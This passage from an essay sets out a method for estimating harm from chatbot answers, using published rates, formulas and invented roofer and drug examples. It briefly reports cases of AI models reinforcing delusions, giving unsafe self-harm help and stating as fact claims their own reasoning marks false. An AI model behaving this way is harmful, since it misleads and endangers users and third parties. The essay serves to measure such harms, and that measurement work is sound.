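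Replay is also limited by sample size. OpenAI says it cannot measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The sample also leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who do not let OpenAI train on their data. People with embarrassing or dangerous questions may well prefer a temporary chat, so the sample could underrepresent the harms that an evaluator cares about.

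### Rates that providers have published

Providers have published several rates from real use, but with different denominators. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives shares of weekly users and of messages. Sharma and colleagues give shares of conversations from one week in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues give shares of GPT-5.4's replies from two weeks in March 2026.

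| Source | What it counted | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Weekly users |
| | The same | 0.01% | Messages |
| | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Weekly users |
| | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | Messages |
| | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Weekly users |
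| | The same | 0.03% | Messages |
| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | Conversations |
| | Signs that such a distortion had taken hold | 0.048% | Conversations |
| Williams and colleagues, March 2026 | Reply reinforces delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 0.0052% | Replies |
| | Reply gives unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 0.0037% | Replies |
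| | Reply contains "fabricated facts" | 0.32% | Replies |

OpenAI's October figures are closer to N than to p, because they measure how often people in a vulnerable state write to ChatGPT, not how often they receive a harmful answer. Of the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Most of them may have received a good reply.

Dividing the 0.0052% of replies that reinforce delusions by the 0.01% of messages that show signs of psychosis or mania does not show that ChatGPT fails half the time. The delusion category also includes paranoid beliefs in people who show no sign of psychosis, and the two figures cover different models, months and groups of users.

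The rate for all traffic can also be much lower than the rate among relevant queries. About 40% of the Claude conversations were about software, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The share was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. An evaluator who multiplied the number of relationship questions by the rate for all conversations would greatly underestimate the total. If p is a share of all replies, N must also count all replies.

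Even a small rate of potentially harmful conversations produces a large total when a chatbot is widely used. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

### What the classifiers miss

Language models labelled these conversations, and no person read them all. When the behaviour is rare, small labelling errors can change the result a lot. Suppose 100 of a million messages show real signs of psychosis. A classifier finds 80 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, which adds about 100. It would report a rate of 0.018% instead of 0.01%, and more than half of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and says that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The estimates can also be too low, since a person in crisis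 may show no sign of it in the chat.

Sharma and colleagues used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations before a larger one graded the rest. The small model kept almost 90% of the relevant ones, so the study probably missed about a tenth at that step. The larger model's grade was within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but the scale had only four levels, and one level separates moderate from severe. The researchers could also see only one conversation at a time, so they could not detect cases where someone acted on a false belief and never mentioned it to Claude again. For this reason, they consider 0.048% a likely lower bound.

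The definition of "fabricated facts" leaves a larger gap in measuring harm to third parties. OpenAI's grader looks for replies that present something as true although the model's written reasoning indicates that it is not, so honest mistakes do not count. If the model's reasoning treats the roofer's conviction as real, the 0.32% does not include the false accusation.

Users' reactions provide another signal. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using models to find unknown failures from how users respond. This should work well for mistakes that users notice, but a homeowner who believes the false claim about a conviction has no reason to complain. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

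### Estimating N from outside

An outsider can estimate p for a public chatbot by asking it questions, but cannot see how often other people ask the same questions. Providers publish total numbers of users or messages, and sometimes the share of use for broad topics, but not the number of questions about a particular drug or business.

For summaries at the top of search results, search volume is a fairly good substitute for N, because each search is a chance for the summary to appear. It is a much weaker substitute for chatbots. Suppose people search for the roofer's name 300 times a month, and the evaluator guesses that chatbots get between 5% and 50% as many questions about him. N is then between 180 and 1,800 a year, and at p = 2%, between about 4 and 36 answers a year contain the accusation. The whole tenfold range comes from the guess about chatbots. The estimate also leaves out homeowners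 who ask for a good local roofer without naming anyone and might get a warning about this one.

Public collections of conversations can help estimate how many users ask about a common topic. If 30 of 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations, were about stopping a prescription drug, the same share of a service's 100 million daily conversations would be about 30,000. Chance alone would make anything from 20,000 to 43,000 plausible. The larger problem is that WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and its users were not typical. It is also far too small to estimate how many users ask about one particular roofer.

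WildChat works better as a source of realistic questions for estimating p. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of its conversations with each of three OpenAI models and compared the results with the real rates. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. The better of two models had the better WildChat estimate 64% of the time, which is only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Outsiders also cannot read a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although that difference could be due to chance.

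Only the provider can count how many users received the same harmful answer about a named person or business. Without that count, figures such as the 2.8 million users alleged by the plaintiff in *Starbuck* are guesses.

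## Combining the parts into an estimate of harm

An evaluator can calculate how many harmful answers a chatbot gives in a year from the number of relevant queries (N) and the harmful-answer rate (p). To estimate how much harm those answers do, the evaluator also needs figures for acceptance (a), the onward audience (m) and severity (g).

For harm to a third party, start with N × p, the number of harmful answers. Multiplying by a gives the number of users who believe the answer or act on it. Multiplying by 1 + m adds the people who see an answer because a user passed it on (the 1 is the user). Multiplying by g converts accepting readers into harm:

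$$H = N \times p \times a \times (1 + m) \times g$$

A post needs fewer terms, because V, the number of times people saw it, already includes everyone it reached on the platform:

$$H = V \times a \times g$$

In both formulas, g is the average harm per reader who accepts the claim. It therefore takes the place of r in the earlier formula for reputation, because a reader who accepts the claim but would never hire the roofer lowers the average.

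This combination is a proposed synthesis that no regulator or standards body appears to have adopted, but the basic idea is conventional. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (quoted in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, 2025).

The formulas give gross harm, which includes harm that would have happened without the chatbot's answer. If a homeowner would have heard the same false rumour from a neighbour anyway, the answer added little. Anthropic lists this "counterfactual impact" among the things that Claude should weigh. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) accounts for it by estimating the risk from people who make little or no use of AI, then estimating how much AI adds. An evaluator can similarly estimate the harm that would have happened anyway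 and subtract it from the gross figure.

### A company and a public post

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot gets 20,000 queries a year about a roofing company with branches in several cities, and 2% of its replies falsely say the company was convicted of fraud. Users believe the claim 30% of the time, and through ordinary sharing each user who believes it convinces an average of 0.125 other people (m = 0.125). The chatbot therefore gives 400 false answers a year, which convince 120 users and, through them, 15 other people, for a total of 135.

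Somebody also posts the accusation publicly. The post gets 2,000 views, but a is only 0.1 because people scroll past it. It has 200 believing readers and ranks above the private answers.

If one answer in 10,000 reaches 100,000 people, m rises to 10.125. The private answers then have 1,335 believing readers, and the ranking reverses.

| Invented case | Answers or views | Acceptance | m | Believing readers |
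|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers, ordinary sharing | 400 answers | 0.3 | 0.125 | 135 |
| Public post | 2,000 views | 0.1 | already in the views | 200 |
| Private answers, with rare viral cases | 400 answers | 0.3 | 10.125 | 1,335 |
| Same, but only 1% of viral readers accept the claim | 400 answers | 0.3, or 0.01 for viral readers | 10.125 | 175 |

Almost no actual year comes close to the average of 1,335 believing readers. With 400 answers, the chance that at least one goes viral is about 4%. The other 96% of years have about 135 believing readers, while a viral year has about 30,000. The reversal is also fragile, because it requires at least one answer in about 185,000 to reach 100,000 people and disappears if most people who see the screenshot are laughing at it, as the last row shows.

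Severity can change the ranking too. Suppose half the users who ask about the company are about to buy a roof, compared with one in 50 of everyone else who hears the claim, and each lost customer costs the company £1,000. Then g is £500 for a user and £20 for anyone else. The private answers cost the company £60,300 with ordinary sharing, and the post costs it £4,000. Even at £20 each, the 1,200 extra believers from viral cases add only £24,000. In this example, who the readers are matters much more than whether an answer goes viral.

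### When the user is the victim

For harm to users the audience term drops out. If h is the average harm to a user who receives the harmful answer, allowing for those who ignore it, then:

$$H = N \times p \times h$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users ask ten million times a year how to stop taking a common drug, and 0.01% of the replies contain a dangerous schedule. That is 1,000 dangerous answers. If 10% of those users follow the schedule and one in 20 of them needs hospital treatment, the result is five hospital admissions. A user who shows the answer to a partner who doesn't take the drug adds no further patient, so m has nothing to multiply. (If the partner does take it and follows the schedule, the evaluator should count a second victim.)

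A post with the same schedule might get 100,000 views. If one reader in 200 takes the drug, the post reaches 500 patients. If 2% of them follow the schedule and the medical risk is the same, the post causes half an admission on average. This is a tenth of the harm caused by the private answers, even though the post has 100 times as many readers.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published calculation. They asked how often US users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm got a reply that encouraged or failed to discourage either one. They estimated that there were about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that OpenAI's 0.15% rate of explicit suicidal planning or intent among weekly users held for every chatbot, which gave about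 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

For p, they used OpenAI's test results to assume that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The product was about 2.4 million undesirable replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The rate per conversation fell from 60% in 2024 to about a third in 2025, while the total rose by a factor of 1.7. Reporting only one of these trends would be misleading.

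The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI measured those shares on deliberately challenging conversations, and models usually do better on ordinary ones. The calculation also stops at N × p, which counts bad replies. Nobody knows how many users those replies harmed.

### How other scoring methods compare

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives advice two scores from 1 to 7, one for how likely the particular user is to come to harm and one for how severe the harm would be. Telling a victim of domestic violence to confront the abuser alone gets the top score for likelihood. Like the formula for harm to users, the scoring has no term for audience.

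*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes a measure of what a network's users experience that can also account for severity. This is close to V × g, without acceptance. Meta's prevalence measure is even simpler because it effectively gives every violating view the same a and g.

Some methods rate single events. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* grades the severity of each recorded incident in 13 categories of harm, but MIT warns that this misses diffuse harms that build up across many events. A thousand private answers could cause this kind of harm if each had a small chance of making a roofer lose a job, yet any single answer would be unlikely to enter an incident database.

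A more basic disagreement is whether to multiply probability by severity at all. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that multiplying can give a low score to a very grave but very unlikely harm. Yet the AI Act bans some practices largely because their effects are so severe. The researchers argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator ranks systems by severity and considers probability second.

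This is a good reason to set some harms aside before calculating anything. An evaluator who finds that a model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon shouldn't wait to see whether N × p × g exceeds the figure for false claims about roofers. But multiplication works well for most private answers, where the harm is moderate and the main uncertainty is how often it happens.

### Ranges instead of single values

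A result of 135 believing readers looks precise, but an outsider would know few of the inputs well. Mengesha and colleagues give each quantity an *uncertainty factor*, u, so that the evaluator is 95% confident that the true value lies between the central value divided by u and the central value multiplied by u. This suits quantities that cannot be negative and could be wrong by a multiple. If the errors are independent, the factors combine like this:

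$$\ln u_H = \sqrt{(\ln u_N)^2 + (\ln u_p)^2 + (\ln u_a)^2 + (\ln u_{1+m})^2}$$

Here are plausible factors for an outsider studying the roofing company, leaving out viral cases:

| Input | Central value | Factor | 95% range | Share of total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 20,000 | 3 | 6,700–60,000 | 42% |
| p | 2% | 3 | 0.7–6% | 42% |
| a | 0.3 | 2 | 0.15–0.6 | 17% |
| 1 + m | 1.125 | 1.1 | 1.02–1.24 | under 1% |

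The combined factor is about 5.5, so the range is about 25 to 740 believing readers. Multiplying all the low values and then all the high ones would give 7 to 2,700, which is too wide because the four inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

For the post, the platform displays the number of views, so only a is uncertain. If a could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, the post has between 67 and 600 believing readers. The two ranges overlap heavily, and on these assumptions there is about a 35% chance that more readers believed the private answers than believed the post. Reporting that percentage is more honest than stating that the post ranks first.

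The central value of 135 is a median, and high values pull the mean up to about 197. An evaluator who plans to add this estimate to others should use the mean. The errors may also be related. Homeowners who ask leading questions may get the false accusation more often and believe it more readily, so p and a could both be high for the same answers. A Monte Carlo simulation can allow for this. It draws a random value for every input, calculates the total, repeats this thousands of times and shows the spread of results.

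A factor of 3 for p is reasonable for a test that replays real conversations, since Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from such tests were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. It is much too small for a test that uses only one wording, given how much rewording changed the results in Angell and colleagues' study.

Classifier mistakes bias p as well as making it uncertain. Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction, where f is the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags and t is the share of harmful items that it catches:

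$$p = \frac{p_{\text{measured}} - f}{t - f}$$

If a classifier gives a rate of 2%, with f = 0.5% and t = 90%, the corrected rate is 1.68%, and the estimated number of readers who believe the answer falls from 135 to 113. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction once f exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate, which happens easily when the harm is rare.

Sometimes an evaluator should not give a number. Mengesha and colleagues give none when experts' plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. The viral part of m would fail this test, because the share of answers that reach 100,000 people could be anywhere from one in 10 million to one in 10,000. An evaluator should therefore leave viral cases out of the main estimate and report them separately, for example as "about 30,000 more believing readers if one answer goes viral".

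### Which input to measure first

The last column of the table of factors is a guide. If the provider told the evaluator the exact value of N, the range would narrow from 25–740 to about 37–500. Learning the exact value of m (without viral cases) would barely narrow it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a more formal version of this test, comparing the distribution of total risk before and after one input is known. Across nine attack scenarios, no single input explained most of the uncertainty. In the roofing example, the uncertainty is less evenly spread across the inputs, so it matters more which one is worked on first.

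Providers and outsiders should both measure p first, because a provider can look up N in its logs and an outsider can't get N without the provider's help. Once p is known to within a factor of about 1.5, acceptance becomes the largest uncertainty that an outsider can reduce. An experiment with false claims about fictional businesses would be a good way to reduce it.

An input to the estimate is worth measuring only if the result could change a decision. If the provider would fix the error whether 25 readers believed it or 740, it should fix the error without doing the study.

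### Employers and readers who already disbelieve

An average over all readers obscures the few who matter most. An evaluator can use the factors that courts consider after splitting readers into groups and giving each group its own values of a and g.

Suppose a chatbot gives 40 people the same false answer about a self-employed roofer. Thirty-six are homeowners, three represent building firms thinking of hiring him, and one is his brother. He loses £500 in profit for each homeowner who believes the answer and a £20,000 job for each firm that does.

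| Reader | Number | a | g | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 36 | 0.3 | £500 | £5,400 |
| Building firms | 3 | 0.3 | £20,000 | £18,000 |
| Brother | 1 | 0 | any | £0 |
| Total | 40 | | | £23,400 |

Three readers out of 40 account for 77% of the harm. If firms check court records before rejecting someone, their value of *a* might fall to 0.1, which would reduce the total to £11,400. The brother adds nothing to the total because he knows the claim is false. A former client who already believed the roofer was a fraudster would also add nothing, because the answer wouldn't have changed his mind.

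This split is especially important for private answers, since employers and lenders look people up by name to decide whether to hire them or lend to them. An evaluator who can't tell from the logs which readers are employers should report the total for several plausible numbers of employers.

### Severity scores as value judgements

No experiment can show how many lost roofing jobs are as bad as one hospital admission, so g is partly a value judgement. Gasiola and colleagues add that money is ill-suited to measuring things like freedom of expression or democracy. Courts sometimes put a price on a right. An EU court, for example, awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred to another country, but few people would think this amount measures what the person lost.

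Counting violating answers without rating their severity assumes they are all equally severe, which is harder to defend than a rough scale. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity, which doesn't require anyone to say exactly how many times worse one harm is than another.

An evaluator can also publish the number of believing readers before applying g, and then state how large g must be to change the conclusion. In the roofing example, the private answers do more harm than the post if a believing reader of the answers costs the company, on average, more than about 1.5 times as much as a believing reader of the post (200 ÷ 135). People who disagree about the exact value of g may well agree that it is above 1.5.

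### Adding small harms together

A sum can also let many trivial harms outweigh a grave one. Dougherty, in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, describes a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A television studio worker is lying on live electric cables, in agony. Switching off the power would end the pain but also cut off the World Cup final for billions of viewers. Adding up the viewers' disappointment could favour leaving the worker there, which seems monstrous. Similarly, if a chatbot's trivial errors waste one minute for each of 30 million users, the total is 57 years, and a naive estimate might rank that loss above somebody's death.

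The objection from Scanlon's case applies only to adding up harms to different people. If one roofer loses 50 jobs through 1,000 separate answers, one person bears the whole loss, so those jobs can be added together. An evaluator should therefore total the harm to each victim first, then sort the victims into bands, such as death or serious injury, loss of a livelihood, and minor inconvenience. Harms should be added only within a band, so that no number of wasted minutes outranks a death.

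Refusing to add harms across users at all would be worse. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) presents the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument against always giving one person an extra year of life rather than giving any number of others an extra minute each. If a million people each took a turn receiving the year, each would gain a year but give up almost a million minutes, or about 1.9 years, so everyone would end up worse off. Chatbot developers face choices like this repeatedly, because each change to a model affects the same large group of users.

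An evaluator should choose the band by what happens to the people who are harmed, not by the average risk per user. If each of ten million users has a one-in-10,000 chance of receiving a dangerous answer, the evaluator should count this as a grave harm to about 1,000 people, even though nobody can name them in advance. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, discusses a case with almost the same numbers, in which a lottery will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers unless you let one identified man die instead. Treating each New Yorker's risk as too small to matter would mean saving the one man, which Francis convincingly rejects.

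Sorting harms into bands still leaves some problems. *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024) examines the view that people should add harms together only when they are close enough in size. In its example, a captain has medicine that is needed on three islands. Without it, one person will die on the first, 1,000 people will each lose an arm on the second, and a million will each lose a finger on the third. Two of the islands are in reach, but the captain can help only one, and fog hides which two they are. The view can support heading for the farther island in every case, even though always heading for the nearer one would give each islander the same chance of rescue and a shorter wait. Anyone who uses bands has to accept some odd results like this at the edges, which is a reason to publish the bands separately instead of combining them into one score.

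### The legal rule against adding

English judges would refuse to add up the harm from 1,000 separate answers. In *Sube & Anor v News Group Newspapers Ltd & Anor*, High Court judge Warby (2018) considered a couple's claim over 22 newspaper articles. Their lawyer argued that constant repetition of words like "shameless" and "arrogant" had caused their reputations "death by a thousand cuts". A lawyer on the other side replied that "nothing plus nothing equals nothing". Warby held that it could not be right to consider the combined effect of every article. According to 5RB, he also held that several less harmful accusations can't add up to serious harm. The UK Supreme Court has since changed how courts assess serious harm, but Mondaq's *The Libel Bible* still includes the rule against combining lesser statements.

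Courts use the rule to decide when one publisher must answer for one statement, which is a different question from the evaluator's. Warby was partly concerned that a claimant might blame one newspaper for what another had printed. That concern mostly disappears when a single chatbot gives all 1,000 answers. The slogan about nothing plus nothing also doesn't fit harms that are small but above zero, because those can add up.

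Australian courts are less strict than English ones. According to Maddocks' *Sticks and stones and serious harm*, an Australian claimant who sues over several publications of the same accusation doesn't have to prove serious harm from each one separately. An evaluator can respect the English rule by assessing the total harm separately from whether any single answer would be likely to support a claim.

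### Privacy and the use of logs

The best figures for N, p and a come from private conversations, and users may reasonably object to anyone reading them. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes that classifiers score only the chatbot's replies, and that developers test the classifiers on synthetic or outside data instead of routinely reading users' chats. Providers would also encrypt the results and delete them when they no longer need them, and nobody would use a flag to judge an individual user.

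These safeguards are sensible, but they make the estimate less accurate. A classifier that never reads the user's messages can estimate p but not whether the user believed the answer. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* also warns that a classifier's probabilities may be accurate on test data but not on real traffic.

A small sample can recover some of what is lost. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 real mental-health conversations to set an upper limit on how often the system missed a user at risk. With no misses in 600 conversations, that limit would be 0.5%. A few hundred conversations from users who agree to take part would be enough to roughly estimate the rate of a harm as common as the 2% in the roofing example. If a harm happens once in a million answers, people can't read enough conversations to estimate its rate without reading more than is acceptable,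 so the evaluator has to rely on automated scoring.

### Developers who choose convenient inputs

A developer that wants a low score can get one by choosing how it measures risk, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". It could collect very little data, observe no harm, and report a probability of zero. It could also define the event as harm from a single answer rather than harm from any of its answers. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, the risk per answer sounds negligible, but a million answers will probably cause at least one such harm.

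An evaluator can make this harder by requiring several definitions side by side and using upper limits where data are missing. Zero failures in 100 trials would then count as "up to 3%", so the developer could lower its estimate by testing more. Forecasts also help if the developer commits to them before seeing the results. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates used to check them, and then published the misses. An outsider can also check p independently. But honest people can still disagree about g and a, so the developer should publish the value of each input as well as the total.

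### Harm that nobody sees

Evaluators should worry most about the objection that a discount for private answers could excuse harm simply because it is hidden. A platform's critics can find a false post and complain, but outsiders can't find 400 false answers each seen by only one user, and the roofer may never learn why customers stopped calling.

The formula does not lower the estimate of harm just because an answer is private. It accounts for the smaller number of readers, then adds up the harm from all private answers. Missing data can make the estimate too low, because an evaluator who has no evidence of harm may enter a zero. The evaluator should instead give a wide range or no estimate.

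Surveys can find some harm that doesn't appear in logs. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that surveys of social network users detect unwanted experiences that platforms' classifiers miss, partly because classifiers lack information about the user's relationship with a harasser. A provider could similarly ask a random sample of users, a week after they looked up a business, whether they had hired it and why. The survey would reveal lost customers that the business can't see. Surveys would work less well for people in crisis, who may not reply, and couldn't reach anyone who had died.

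### A procedure for evaluators

1. Write the question in a form that someone can count. Mengesha and colleagues use the pattern "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", which covers the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For example: among users who ask about this company, how many receive the false conviction per year?
2. List each kind of harm separately, and decide who the victim is. Deal with possible mass casualties first, whatever their expected total.
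3. Estimate N and p for the same group of queries, using many wordings. Correct p for classifier mistakes. If the test finds no failures, use 3 divided by the number of trials as the upper limit.
4. Split the readers into groups, with a separate a and g for each. Set a to zero for readers whose opinion or behaviour would not change.
5. For harm to third parties, include m from ordinary sharing and report viral cases separately. For harm to users, leave m out.
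6. Calculate a range. Abstain if it spans more than a factor of 100.
7. Total the harm for each victim, then count victims in each band of severity.
8. Publish the inputs along with the result, and compare both with what happens later.

Dangerous instructions and sexual images need the formulas given earlier for those harms. The number of people who receive the instructions is N × p × (1 + m), and the number of images made is N × p.

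| Input | Record required | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|
| N | Count of queries on the subject, without the subject's own | Estimate from search volume, with a factor of 3 or more |
| p | Sampled answers with labels, and the classifier's error rates | Ask the public chatbot directly, in many wordings |
| a | Users' later messages, or a follow-up survey | Use the range from experiments |
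| m | Share-link counts, and a survey on who else heard the claim | Assume ordinary sharing and state the viral case separately |
| g | Evidence of what each type of reader could do to the victim | Report believing readers, with the g that would change the ranking |
| V, for a post | The platform's view count | Use reactions as a minimum |
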